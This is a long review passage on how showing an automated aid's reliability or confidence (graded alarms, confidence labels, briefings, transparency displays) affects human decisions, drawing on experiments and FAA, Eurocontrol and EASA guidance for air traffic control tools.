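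A poor aid can leave users worse off than having no aid, either because it distracts them or because they keep following it. An ideal user would avoid both problems by ignoring it completely. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), people may keep depending on an aid below about 75% reliability even when they would do better to ignore it. Any reliability level below which aids start to do harm therefore depends on people's habits as well as the quality of the software.

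Later results do not support a fixed threshold of 70% reliability. In the sonar experiment, an 83% reliable aid did not make practised participants more accurate. They were already about as accurate as the aid when working alone, so comparing the aid's reliability with their own accuracy would have predicted this result better than the 70% rule.

The meta-analysis in Schuler's dissertation found that people used more accurate aids more and checked less. For every 10-point rise in the share of alerts that were true, people accepted alerts without checking about 7 percentage points more often. The figure was about 9 points when the aid gave no alert. These estimates come from straight-line fits, which would smooth over any sudden change at 70%.

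Schuler's experiments show why a threshold can also depend on what else a person is doing. Participants had to detect threats while doing a tracking task, and they accepted slightly less accurate detection so they could focus more on tracking. An aid that is slightly worse than its user can still be worth following if it frees time for a more valuable task.

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested 17 military aviators with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable across four subtasks. Performance was better when the automation was on for a larger share of the time. The aviators chose when to use it, so they may have switched it on when it would help most.

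### Testing reliability and difficulty together

Zhang and colleagues varied an aid's reliability and the task's difficulty in one experiment. They asked 36 students to judge, alone or with an aid, whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse. One aid was right 82% of the time and another 50%, and each had a different avatar. Participants got feedback after every answer, so they could learn which aid was more accurate.

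In the first experiment, each session had only one aid. For difficult shapes, people were almost exactly as fast with the 82% aid as without it. For easy shapes, they were about 15 milliseconds slower with it, a difference well within the margin of error. Even correct advice did not generally make people more efficient, based on a measure that compares the whole spread of response times with and without advice. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the aids helped with difficult shapes, where people need more help.

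The analysis may have hidden some of the effect by excluding four participants who were right less than half the time when the 82% aid gave wrong advice about difficult shapes. The researchers took these low scores as a sign that the participants were not engaged in the task. But someone who could hardly tell the shapes apart and sensibly followed a usually accurate aid would also score poorly on these trials, so the exclusions may have removed the people who relied on the aid most.

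In the second experiment, aids of different reliability appeared in random order. Performance now depended less on the aid's reliability and more on whether a particular piece of advice was right. People apparently found it harder to treat the aids differently when they had to switch between them from one shape to the next. Controllers would face a similar problem with a probe that is more reliable for level aircraft than for climbing ones, because both kinds of pair can appear within the same minute. With a briefing, controllers would not have to discover the difference themselves, but they would still have to switch between the two kinds of pair.

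The experiment varied the aid's overall reliability and, by changing how difficult the shapes were to judge, the user's own accuracy. These are two of the three quantities in the formula for an ideal user's gain. The third is how much the aid's reliability differs between situations, which the experiment did not vary because each aid had a single overall accuracy.

The other studies here did not vary overall and situation-specific reliability together either, so the predicted interaction is still untested. Masalonis told people how reliability differed between situations, as did Woroch and colleagues, but neither study compared aids with different overall reliability. Strickland's group and Gegoff's group compared such aids, but did not tell people in which situations each was weak.

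Some results bear on parts of the prediction. The shift from inhibition to excitation suggests that people consider whether an aid is better than they are, as the prediction requires. If they can make that comparison separately for each situation, a briefing could lead them to treat advice as evidence in easy cases and only as a suggestion in hard ones. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, extra detail improved people's use of correct recommendations more with the 65% aid than with the 90% aid. But the experiment had no condition without an aid, so there is no way to tell which aid was closer to the participants' own accuracy.

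Rein and colleagues expected a different pattern, arguing that people who know when an aid is weak should suffer less from a poor aid and gain more from a good one. An ideal user would gain little from this knowledge when the aid is very poor or very good. But real users follow poor aids too much and good aids too little, so Rein and colleagues could still be right.

An experiment could compare the two predictions by giving people the 60%, 80% and 90% reliable aids from the earlier calculations, with and without the separate figures for easy and hard cases. It would need many participants. Suppose the information adds 5 percentage points of accuracy with the 80% aid and nothing with the 90% aid, and that accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 7 points. Researchers would need about 60 people in each of four groups, or nearly 250 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting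 this difference. If people combine the advice with their own judgement, the predicted gains shrink to 2.4 and 0.7 points, and the total needed rises to about 2,100. Testing each person with several aids would reduce these numbers, but Hah and colleagues had only twelve participants in their simulation with working controllers, and Willems and colleagues had only eight in theirs.

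## Experiments that showed the aid's confidence case by case

When a display shows the aid's confidence beside each piece of advice, controllers do not have to remember from a briefing which situations the aid handles poorly. For example, a controller who sees "60%" beside an alert does not have to notice that one of the aircraft is climbing or recall that the aid is weak on climbs. The display can also mark doubtful cases that share no visible feature.

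To use case-by-case confidence, a controller has to believe the software's estimate of its own accuracy. Engineers can check such estimates by collecting all the alerts marked 60% and counting how many were right. A controller cannot do this during a shift, and the estimate may be worst where the software lacks information. If an aircraft makes a turn that nobody has entered in the flight plan, for example, a conflict probe may show high confidence in a conflict that will never happen.

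The experiments described in this section all come from outside air traffic control. Their participants were flight instructors dealing with ice, student pilots watching a cockpit traffic display, and people who chose vehicles for missions, ran a simulated chemical plant, sorted images by colour or screened baggage.

### Icing advice for pilots

Ice can make an aircraft lose lift and stall, so pilots have to respond to it quickly and correctly. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested an aid meant to help pilots detect and handle icing. The aid used a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other also saw a continuously updated graph of its confidence.

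The pilots who saw the graph had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. Perhaps pilots who know that the advice was doubtful are quicker to suspect a wrong diagnosis when the situation does not improve. If so, confidence information can be useful after a decision as well as before it.

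The display also had a drawback. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports that the icing aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% when it was low. Many pilots reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, including the quarter of it that was right.

With this aid, rejecting all low-confidence advice was a reasonable rule. For every 100 low-confidence recommendations, a pilot who follows it discards about 25 good ones and avoids about 75 bad ones. If an aid is right only 25% of the time on a yes-or-no question, reversing its answers would make them right 75% of the time.

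The same habit would be dangerous with a conflict probe. In the FAA's tests, fewer than one alert in four was a true conflict, even with the best settings. A controller who dismissed every doubtful alert would usually be right, but would sometimes ignore two aircraft on course to lose separation.

### "Somewhat" and "highly" confident

Tatasciore and colleagues tested confidence information on an aid that was usually right even when its confidence was low. In their experiment, 131 students chose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. Each mission weighted these factors differently, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's scores.

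The aid recommended one vehicle and was right on 75% of missions. Students had up to 25 seconds to accept its choice or pick the other vehicle, and then found out whether they and the aid had been right. For 67 of the students, each recommendation was labeled "somewhat" or "highly" confident, which they had learned in training meant 60% or 90% confidence. The other 64 saw no labels.

The labels were accurate. In every 100 missions, the aid was labelled "somewhat" confident in 50 and was right in 30 of those (60%). It was labelled "highly" confident in the other 50 and was right in 45 (90%). Students who practised without the aid were right on about 83% of missions, so they were more accurate than the aid when it was labelled "somewhat" confident and less accurate when it was labelled "highly" confident. An ideal user would therefore gain from knowing which label applied.

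In the table, the share of decisions that were right is a calculation from the published averages.

| | Aid right | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Decisions right | Bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Somewhat" confident | 60% | 87% | 74% | 82% | −0.23 |
| "Highly" confident | 90% | 91% | 64% | 88% | −0.53 |
| All missions, labels shown | 75% | 89% | 72% | 85% | −0.33 |
| All missions, no labels | 75% | 88% | 73% | 84% | −0.31 |

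Participants used the labels. When the aid was "highly" confident, they accepted more of its advice, both right and wrong, made correct decisions in 10.3 seconds instead of 12.0, and rated their workload lower. But students with labels did no better overall than students without them, and the two groups did not differ significantly in trust, decision time or workload.

Tatasciore and colleagues explain that the two labels appeared equally often, so the shifts they caused roughly cancelled out. The researchers fixed how many right and wrong recommendations received each label but otherwise assigned the labels to missions at random, so the "somewhat" missions should have been no harder for the students than the others. The group without labels can therefore serve as a baseline for both kinds of mission.

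Compared with that baseline, the labels led students to accept about 1.4 more correct recommendations in every 50 "highly" confident missions, but also about 0.5 more wrong ones. In every 50 "somewhat" confident missions, students rejected slightly more wrong recommendations but also slightly more correct ones, so their accuracy did not improve. Overall, the labels added less than one correct decision in 100.

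### How well students could have used the labels

Signal detection theory gives the best response to each label. If *p* is the chance that the advice is right, an ideal user sets the bias at

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / *d*′.

The students' average rates imply a sensitivity of about 1.8. For "somewhat" confident advice, the formula gives a bias of about −0.2, close to the students' −0.23. For "highly" confident advice, it gives −1.2, but the students' bias was only −0.53. They therefore gave too little weight to the "highly" confident advice, though they weighted the "somewhat" confident advice about correctly.

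When the aid marked its advice "highly" confident, an ideal user with the same sensitivity as the students would accept 98% of the right advice and reject only 37% of the wrong advice, and so be right on 92% of missions. The students were right on 88%, slightly less than if they had accepted all of this advice without checking it. This fits the "sluggish" shift in threshold described earlier.

The calculation treats both kinds of error as equally serious. The students' extra caution would be easier to defend if accepting wrong advice could cause a collision.

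The ideal response would have raised accuracy only from about 85% without labels to 87% with them, because students could already use their own evidence to catch many of the aid's errors. The experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference of about 2 points. If accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 7 points, groups of this size have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3.4 points. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit from the labels than against a small one.

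The labels were unrelated to the missions' difficulty, so students judged the "somewhat" missions as well as the others. A real conflict probe, however, is likely to be least confident about encounters that controllers also find hard, so they would gain less from overruling it.

### Why transparency helped

In half their missions, the same students also received transparency information in three bar graphs, which showed how the aid had calculated each vehicle's scores and which conditions it had taken into account. If the aid had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from the graph. An error did not always make the recommendation wrong, so students could not simply reject every recommendation that contained one.

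| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Sensitivity (*d*′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, low transparency | 85% | 72% | 1.79 |
| No labels, high transparency | 91% | 73% | 2.18 |
| Labels, low transparency | 87% | 72% | 1.83 |
| Labels, high transparency | 91% | 73% | 2.13 |

Transparency raised the share of correct decisions by about five percentage points in the group without labels and three in the group with labels. With transparency, students also decided faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the aid more.

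A confidence label shows how likely the advice is to be right but gives no evidence about the vehicles. It can alert students to doubtful advice, but they still have to find the error. The graphs made errors easier to find because students could compare the aid's calculations with the map. Confidence information can improve sensitivity within each kind of case only if it prompts students to look more closely and they find something they had missed.

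Tatasciore and colleagues had expected the confidence labels and the graphs to work together, because theories of machine monitoring predict that people look where they expect to find useful information. Students should therefore have checked the graphs when the aid was "somewhat" confident. The researchers found no sign of this. With the graphs on display, students still accepted correct advice less often when the aid was "somewhat" confident (89%) than when it was "highly" confident (93%).

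Transparency helped students recognise correct advice but hardly helped them reject wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the aid. Gegoff and colleagues also found that transparency did not prevent misuse in a similar task.

### Graded alarms

A simpler way to show confidence is to give an alarm more levels than on and off. Researchers call this a likelihood alarm. It might show red for a probable hazard, amber for a possible one and green for none.

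Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested an early graded alarm with four levels. According to Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people responded to the alarms while doing a tracking task, in which they kept a moving marker on target. Graded alarms improved their responses to the alarms when the tracking was difficult but did not improve the tracking itself. Only four people took part, so the result is only suggestive.

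In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger test with 60 participants in a simulated chemical plant. One task was to work out how much of each chemical to order. The other was to repair faulty containers, with help from an alarm that gave a diagnosis every eight seconds. Half the participants had a two-level alarm and half had a three-level one. Both alarms reacted to the same 68 containers in every 100, but the three-level version divided these into 16 red alarms, 14 of which were true, and 52 amber warnings.

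Among participants who could not check whether an alert was true, those with the two-level alarm acted on about two-thirds of alerts. Those with the three-level alarm acted on 99% of red alarms and 31% of amber warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions.

The other participants could open a picture that showed whether a container was faulty. Those with the two-level alarm checked 92% of its alerts. Those with the three-level alarm checked 92% of amber warnings but only 37% of red alarms, and acted on the remaining red alarms immediately. With the picture available, the two groups made about the same number of wrong decisions, because nearly everyone checked it before acting when it mattered.

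Participants with graded alarms completed more orders correctly whether or not they could check the alarms. When they could check, graded alarms did not improve repairs but saved time that participants could spend on the orders. This matches the earlier calculation of when a check is worth the time.

Participants also trusted the graded alarm more than the two-level alarm, although both reacted to the same containers. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people do not see a false warning as a failure in the way a false alarm is, because the amber message meant only that something was "possibly" wrong. Higher trust in a graded aid may therefore come partly from its more cautious wording. When participants could check alerts, trust in the graded alarm fell over the session, while trust in the two-level alarm rose slightly.

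Checking was unusually useful in the chemical plant experiment because the picture was easy to read and gave a definite answer. But a controller who looks more closely at a conflict predicted to occur in twelve minutes may still not know what will happen.

### Student pilots and nearby aircraft

The experiment closest to air traffic control found no such benefit. Wickens and Colcombe asked student pilots to watch a cockpit display for aircraft that would pass within three miles, while doing a joystick tracking task that stood in for flying. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds. The alert was right about 75% of the time and had either two or three levels. In the three-level version, the middle level was for aircraft that would pass three or four miles away.

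Two experiments each included 12 pilots. The two-level alert produced equal numbers of misses and false alarms in the first experiment and four times as many false alarms as misses in the second.

Graded alerts did not improve the pilots' overall accuracy in either experiment. In the first, they increased tracking error by about 7%, and they shortened response times when tracking was easy but lengthened them when it was difficult. In the second, when tracking was difficult, graded alerts reduced sensitivity, and the visual ones also slowed responses.

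One reason may be that the top level of the graded alert was hardly more trustworthy than the plain alert. The numbers of true and false alerts allow a comparison.

| | Share of plain alerts that were true | Share of top-level graded alerts that were true | Share of middle-level alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 78% | 81% | 48% |
| Second experiment | 72% | 71% | 50% |

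The top-level alert gave pilots almost no more reason to act without checking than the plain alert did. In the chemical plant, only about 30 of every 100 containers were faulty, so fewer than half of the 68 plain alerts could have been true, compared with 88% of the red alarms. Participants there could save a lot of time by acting on red alarms immediately.

Wiczorek and Manzey also object that the middle level in the pilots' task showed distance instead of likelihood. Red and yellow alerts on the US conflict probe likewise show how close two aircraft are predicted to come, not how certain that prediction is. A controller who takes a yellow alert to be probably false would be judging its reliability by a colour that does not directly measure it.

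The two kinds of cockpit alert may also not have been equally good at detecting conflicts. Wickens and Colcombe give the graded alert's sensitivity in the first experiment as 1.15 in one place and about 1.55 in another, compared with 1.33 for the plain alert.

### Better information, same accuracy

Experiments in which people had no other task have mostly found no benefit from graded information. Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments with orange and blue images. In one, the aid gave only an answer, and in the other two it also estimated the strength of its evidence. Participants performed about equally well either way.

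Participants might have had trouble understanding the aid's estimate, so Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, presented it as a raw value, a likelihood ratio such as 39 to 1, a confidence rating, or words with or without a graphic. The format made little difference, and participants remained well short of the ideal.

With an aid that was right 93% of the time, graded information could improve accuracy only slightly. If the user's errors were independent of the aid's, an ideal user who was as accurate alone as the participants in the first three experiments would reach nearly 95% with the aid's plain answers and about 96% with its graded ones. The participants reached only about 90% with the aid, and more detail about its confidence did not close that gap.

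The format of likelihood information can matter in other tasks. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) reviews an experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson in which people used an imperfect aid to tell friendly soldiers from others. Participants distinguished them better, and relied on the aid more appropriately, with an integrated display of the likelihood information than with a separate one. The paper also describes a simulated sonar task in which rings showing the likelihood of a target did not help people tell targets from noise.

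*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), the newest of these experiments, found a disadvantage in showing the aid's confidence. Students looked for weapons and other forbidden items in images of baggage. One version of the aid marked each bag "Danger" or "Safe", while the other could also mark bags "Warning" or "Possible safe" when it was less confident. Three groups of six people used aids that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and each person used both versions.

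The four-level messages made no significant difference when the aid was 70% or 80% reliable. When it was 90% reliable, participants' sensitivity averaged 1.87 with four-level messages and about 2.8 with two-level messages. The aid alone had a sensitivity of 2.56, so participants did worse with the four-level messages than if they had accepted all of its answers.

The information itself cannot explain that drop. At 90% reliability, the aid gave one of its two confident messages for 84 of every 100 images and was right on 80 of those, or 95%. It gave a doubtful message for the other 16 and was right on only 10. A user could have accepted the confident answers and concentrated on the doubtful ones. Perhaps the doubtful messages made participants suspicious of the aid in general, or perhaps participants struggled to remember what the four messages meant.

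With six people in each group, a few unusual participants could also have produced the result. Zhou excluded one person who was less accurate than the aid, reasoning that this person had misunderstood or ignored the instructions. But the main finding for graded messages at 90% reliability was also that people performed worse than the aid, so doing worse doesn't reliably show that someone misunderstood the task.

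Other findings give some support to the direction of this result. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, people fell further short of the ideal as the aid's reliability rose from 60% to 96%. The students choosing vehicles also overruled the aid too often when it was "highly" confident. Both findings suggest that it is harder for a confidence display to persuade users to accept good advice than to make them suspicious of bad advice.

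### Does a second task make the difference?

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that graded information helps mainly when another task competes for attention. People with only one task can examine everything, but people short of time need a quick way to decide what to check. The same reasoning would explain why training helped only under high workload in the FAA's rerouting experiment. The next table compares this idea with the results and adds a visual search experiment by St. John and Manes (2002) that Wickens and Colcombe describe.

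| Experiment | Competing task | Effect of graded information |
|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter | Flying the aircraft | Fewer stalls |
| Sorkin and colleagues | Tracking | Better responses to alarms when tracking was difficult |
| Wiczorek and Manzey | Ordering chemicals | More correct orders; fewer wrong repairs if checking was impossible |
| Wickens and Colcombe | Tracking | No overall benefit and some costs |
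| St. John and Manes | None | More accurate search |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | None | No overall effect |
| Bartlett and McCarley | None | No benefit in any format |
| Zhou | None | No significant effect, or a cost at 90% reliability |

Three of the four experiments with a competing task found a benefit, compared with one of the four without. This pattern favours the explanation, but the experiments also differed in their aids, displays and participants, any of which could be responsible.

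Experiments that made the competing task easier or harder provide a better test, because everything else stays the same. The two in the table had conflicting results. Graded alarms helped Sorkin's four participants when tracking was difficult, but for the 24 student pilots, difficult tracking exposed the alarms' disadvantages. A busy pilot may have too little attention left to interpret an extra alarm level, especially a visual one.

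Users may therefore need confidence information when they have a competing task, but it helps only if it separates advice they can accept at once from advice they should check. The chemical plant's red alarms did this, but the top-level cockpit alerts did not. This explanation fits both experiments, although neither was designed to test it. A direct test would keep the same aid and vary both the competing task and the accuracy of the confidence levels.

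### Which figure to show, and how often

People with a competing task may still be shown the wrong kind of reliability figure. Du and colleagues compared three kinds in an experiment with 60 participants, who kept simulated drones level while searching the drones' photographs for a person. Participants could see only one task at a time, and switching took half a second. An imperfect aid warned them when it detected someone.

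One group of participants learned the aid's overall reliability. A second group learned its predictive values, meaning how likely an alert, or the absence of one, was to be right. A third group learned its hit rate and correct rejection rate. The third group relied on the aid less appropriately and scored lower than the other two.

A hit rate is the chance of an alert when there is a threat, but a user who has just received an alert needs to know the chance that there is a threat. People find it hard to work out one from the other. The hypothetical probe in the quiet sector had a hit rate of 95%, but only 16% of its alerts were for real threats. A controller who saw "95%" beside one of those alerts could easily think a threat was almost certain.

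An earlier experiment by Bagheri and Jamieson found no apparent benefit from telling people how an aid's reliability depended on the context, even though participants had three tasks to do at once and should have welcomed the help. The figures they received were essentially hit rates, which Du and colleagues think could explain the result.

A display also need not show confidence all the time. In the MIT thesis *Situational Cueing for Trust Calibration in Automated Systems* (2022), Forsey-Smerek developed messages that interrupt the user only when the task or the conditions change enough to affect how far to trust the automation. The messages concern a whole situation, as a briefing does, but they appear live, so the user does not have to recognise the situation unaided.

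The 64 participants in a simulated mission generally described the cues as helpful but not required, and valued them less when they appeared too often. Because of problems in running the experiment, Forsey-Smerek could not conclude whether the cues improved trust calibration. A later analysis of participants' strategies showed that personal biases and mistaken ideas about how the automation worked affected how well they calibrated their trust.

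A conflict probe could use such a cue when its wind forecasts are missing, because the missing data affects many alerts at once. A cue for every climbing aircraft would repeatedly interrupt a controller in a busy sector. A small confidence label beside each of those alerts would be less disruptive, but it would need to separate the alerts more usefully than the cockpit system did.

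## Official guidance on showing reliability in air traffic control tools

Experiments disagree about when reliability information helps, but designers of air traffic control tools still have to decide how to present it. The FAA's 2019 handbook, by Zingale and Woroch, gives them guidelines for decision aid displays and user training. The guidelines draw on published research, FAA studies of novices and interviews with six people who had attended workshops on new traffic management tools. They are not certification policy. Zingale and Woroch acknowledge that there is little research on such tools, but offer the guidelines "with confidence as the best available to date".

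| Guideline | Main evidence cited |
|---|---|
| State how reliable or certain recommendations are | Studies of trust, graded alarms and agreement with an imperfect aid |
| State the conditions in which reliability rises or falls | The 2017 rerouting experiment |
| Show those conditions prominently on the main display | None |
| Teach users about reliability, with examples and practice problems | Training studies, including Masalonis's |
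| Give one recommendation when reliability is high and several when it is low | The 2017 rerouting experiment |

Another guideline sets 70% reliability as the minimum for giving a recommendation. It is based partly on an experiment that cannot show 70% is enough, because even the less reliable aid resolved conflicts 80% of the time.

### Stating how reliable the advice is

Zingale and Woroch expect reliability information to protect users' trust when an aid makes mistakes. They cite Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), who found that people trust automation at first, lose trust quickly when they see errors, and trust it more if they learn why the errors occur. This finding supports explaining an aid's errors more strongly than it supports showing a reliability percentage.

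They also cite Thomas, Wickens and Rantanen (2003), who found that pilots accepted false conflict alerts more readily when the alerts showed how soon the conflict would happen. The pilots understood that an early alert was more likely to be false, because the situation had more time to change. Time to conflict is therefore a simple form of situation-specific reliability information, and a conflict probe already calculates it. But pilots who tolerate false alerts better are not necessarily better at recognising them.

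To show that reliability information also improves decisions, Zingale and Woroch rely on Wiegmann's experiment, which, as they describe it, had no informed group.

Zingale and Woroch mention green for more reliable recommendations and yellow for less reliable ones as one possible format, though they stress that their examples are not recommendations for particular colours. The US conflict probe already uses yellow to show the predicted distance between two aircraft, so using it for reliability too would conflict with their guideline on consistent symbols. Their other suggestion, a bar or circle that fills as reliability rises, avoids this problem.

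### Putting the conditions on the main display

The 2017 experiment supports combining a label with training, since the algorithm's name on the screen meant nothing to untrained participants. It did not test a label that stated the aid's reliability in plain words, or compare label positions on the screen.

The argument for putting reliability information on the main display is still reasonable, because alerts there helped controllers correct an error sooner in the FAA's 2016 simulation. But those alerts may also have slightly reduced controllers' awareness of the traffic, and reliability information could have the same drawback.

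A code such as "Algorithm X" is also easy to misremember. When Zingale and Woroch describe the experiment, they give X as the better algorithm for westbound traffic and Y for eastbound, but the trained participants learned the opposite. A display could avoid this problem by showing a message such as "less reliable for westbound flights".

In the handbook, Zingale and Woroch want the conditions that affect reliability to stay in view, but the factors behind a recommendation to appear only on request, to reduce clutter. The students who chose vehicles for missions benefited from explanations but hardly at all from confidence labels, which might suggest the opposite priority. But those students had no other task, and a busy controller may not have time to read an explanation.

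### A display of recent forecast accuracy

Zingale and Woroch describe a working example, the Route Availability Planning Tool, which helps traffic managers plan departures around thunderstorms. Its weather data comes from a system that forecasts rain and storm height. The system also scores, in real time, the accuracy of its recent 30-, 60- and 120-minute forecasts. Traffic managers can show these scores on the map or in a movable table. Some reported using the scores for their airport to decide how much to believe the current forecast.

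These scores measure how accurate past forecasts were, rather than the confidence assigned to a particular forecast. Each look-ahead time has its own score, so a manager planning a departure two hours away can use the score for two-hour forecasts instead of the one for 30-minute forecasts.

Past forecast scores are useful only if the weather in the next hour resembles the weather in the last few. At 3 p.m., the latest 120-minute score measures the accuracy of a forecast made at 1 p.m. If scattered storms began to merge at 2:45 p.m., the scores would mostly reflect the earlier weather, which was easier to forecast. The scores also measure only the forecast's accuracy, so they do not show how often the tool's departure advice is right. Zingale and Woroch report that managers use the scores but cite no study of whether the scores improve decisions.

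A conflict probe could score its predicted positions in the same way. If aircraft that had received no new instructions were all 3 miles ahead of the positions predicted ten minutes earlier, the display could show a warning that the wind forecast was probably wrong. Alerts would be hard to score this way, because controllers usually act before anyone can see whether an alert was right.

### One recommendation or several

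The guideline on the number of recommendations repeats the 2017 report's unsupported claim that three recommendations worked better than one when the aid was unreliable. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.264).

Woroch and colleagues found that the effect of the number of recommendations depended on reliability (*p* = 0.005), but this is not enough to support the guideline. The same result would appear if one recommendation were better with a reliable aid and the number made no difference with an unreliable one.

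The experiment also did not test the best reason for offering several options, which is that a longer list is more likely to include the right one. Suppose a tool's first choice is the best route 50% of the time, and its top three include the best route 80% of the time. A user who can compare routes well could choose the best route up to 30 percentage points more often by seeing all three. This gain was impossible in the experiment's unreliable scenarios because the three recommendations never included the best route.

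Under a related guideline, busy users should get "fewer, more reliable recommendations." Shortening a list does not make its first item more accurate. In the finding cited for the guideline, high workload lowered scores and increased reliance on the aid, but this does not show that a shorter list would help. Participants' own ratings of the task's demands suggest otherwise.

The two guidelines also conflict when a user is busy and the tool is unreliable, because one calls for several recommendations and the other for few. Later in the handbook, Zingale and Woroch suggest that a busy user could request several options from an unreliable tool. Designers most need clear advice for this combination, since participants scored lowest under it.

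### Training users on reliability

The guideline on training addresses a gap that FAA researchers found in 2017 when they reviewed online courses for traffic management tools. The courses typically left out reliability, and some taught a series of button presses without explaining their purpose.

Zingale and Woroch cite Masalonis as evidence that training helps users establish trust. Masalonis's experiment supports using training to calibrate trust, but not to improve decisions.

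The handbook also recommends hands-on practice, citing the education theorist John Dewey and comments from the people interviewed. Woroch and Zingale, who wrote the handbook, published an experiment on this question in the same month, *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools* (2019), but the handbook's reference list does not include it. They taught the rerouting task to eight new volunteers with slides alone and compared them with earlier participants who had tried out the software between slides.

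Woroch and Zingale found no evidence that the interactive lessons improved performance in the main task. The interactive group did better only on the first practice scenario. With such small groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The slides also let people set their own pace and gave them feedback, both of which Woroch and Zingale recommended adding to the FAA's courses. They still saw some value in a better start, since users may abandon a tool if their first impression of it is poor.

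Practice is also a slow way to learn where an aid is weak. Suppose trainees see five easy cases, in which the aid is right 95% of the time, and five hard ones, in which it is right 65% of the time. About one trainee in five would see no more errors in the hard cases than in the easy ones. An instructor can tell trainees about the difference directly and use practice to show them how to handle it.

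### Eurocontrol's trust principles

Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, published its own advice on trust 16 years before the handbook. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, 2003) lists 22 voluntary principles drawn from simulations, research and visits to control centres in Rome, Malmö and Stockholm. Kelly describes them as based as much on practical experience as on science.

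Kelly says training should lead controllers to distrust a system when it is unreliable, so more trust is not the goal. Controllers should also learn why an aid makes errors and under what conditions. Kelly expects trust to grow if they can find ways to compensate for those errors.

The 22 principles do not include showing reliability information on the display. Kelly relies on briefings, simulator sessions that include common errors, and a period of "shadow" operation, in which controllers watch the new system handle real traffic before they depend on it. The FAA handbook recommends both training and displaying this information, so controllers rely less on memory.

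Some of Kelly's advice could mislead controllers about reliability. Controllers in Rome first used their new system at night, when traffic was light, and gained confidence that it worked. If conflicts are rarer at night, a smaller share of alerts will be true than during the day. Controllers who learned how much to trust alerts from those night sessions might then trust them too little in busy traffic.

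Kelly also suggests that controllers will accept "a false alarm rate of a few per cent" from a short-range conflict alert that never misses a close conflict. Designers need to know what the percentage refers to, because most alerts can still be false at such a rate, as they were in the FAA's Washington tests.

### New rules for AI tools

European regulators are moving from voluntary advice about controllers' trust to requirements for the software. In November 2025, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed detailed specifications for the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the public had three months to comment. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team, and includes guidance on human factors. EASA planned a second proposal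 for 2026 to apply this framework to the rules for specific areas of aviation.

EASA wrote the specifications in response to the EU's AI Act of 2024, particularly its requirements for high-risk systems. Article 13 of the Act requires providers of these systems to state in the instructions how accurate the system is expected to be and which known circumstances could affect its accuracy. Kelly wanted controllers to learn much the same thing in training. If aviation rules adopted this requirement, Kelly's advice would become an obligation, but a provider could meet it by putting the information in a manual, without showing it beside an alert.

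The FAA's general design standard recommends showing more information on the display. Under the 2016 edition, which Zingale and Woroch reprint in part, decision aids should indicate how certain their analysis is, give the reason for that estimate, and alert the user when a problem is beyond their capability. These provisions apply to decision aids in general, whether or not they use AI, and come from a 2002 guide for nuclear plants.

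A confidence figure could be more useful if the tool also gave the reason for it. A controller who sees only "60%" knows to be careful, but adding "climb rate uncertain" lets them know what to watch. A short reason might therefore provide some of the benefit of transparency without a full explanation.

Retraining an AI tool can also change where it is weak. Controllers would then need a new briefing. Without one, they might keep checking cases the tool now handles well and accept its advice in cases where it has become worse.

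### Giving the software only some of the flights

All of this guidance assumes that the controller decides when to accept an aid's advice. Another approach is to divide the flights between software and the controller. The Maastricht centre, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany, is developing a system in which software would fully control routine flights and controllers would keep the complex ones. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) studied this approach with professional controllers from the centre.

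This could provide the benefits of situation-specific information without making the controller switch between trusting and doubting the same aid. De Rooij adds that a human and an automated controller would never share control of a flight.

The benefit depends on sorting the flights correctly. De Rooij showed controllers snapshots of real traffic, each with one added flight, and asked how complex that flight was. Their ratings varied, but they reliably identified the simplest and the most complex flights. Possible interactions with other aircraft seemed to matter most. The ratings measured difficulty for a controller, which may differ from difficulty for the software. A flight that looks simple on the display can be hard for software that has not received a recent change to the flight's route.

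Dividing the flights also does not fully divide the work, because a conflict involves two aircraft. If software controls six of ten flights in a sector and a person controls four, the flights form 45 possible pairs. The software controls both aircraft in 15 pairs, and the person controls both in 6. In the other 24, more than half of the total, each controls one aircraft.

In de Rooij's first simulation, controllers could choose which flights to hand over to the software. They mostly ignored the display's suggestions, so controllers can disregard advice about when to use automation just as they can any other advice. Most also rejected dividing the work by area, with the software running one sector and the controller another, and preferred to divide it based on how flights interact.

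The final and most realistic simulation compared that kind of division with a simpler one based on traffic flows. Controllers preferred the interaction-based version, which was also slightly more efficient. De Rooij concluded that the software should be able to give the same instructions as controllers and follow the same agreements between control centres, partly to reduce conflicts between human-controlled and software-controlled flights.

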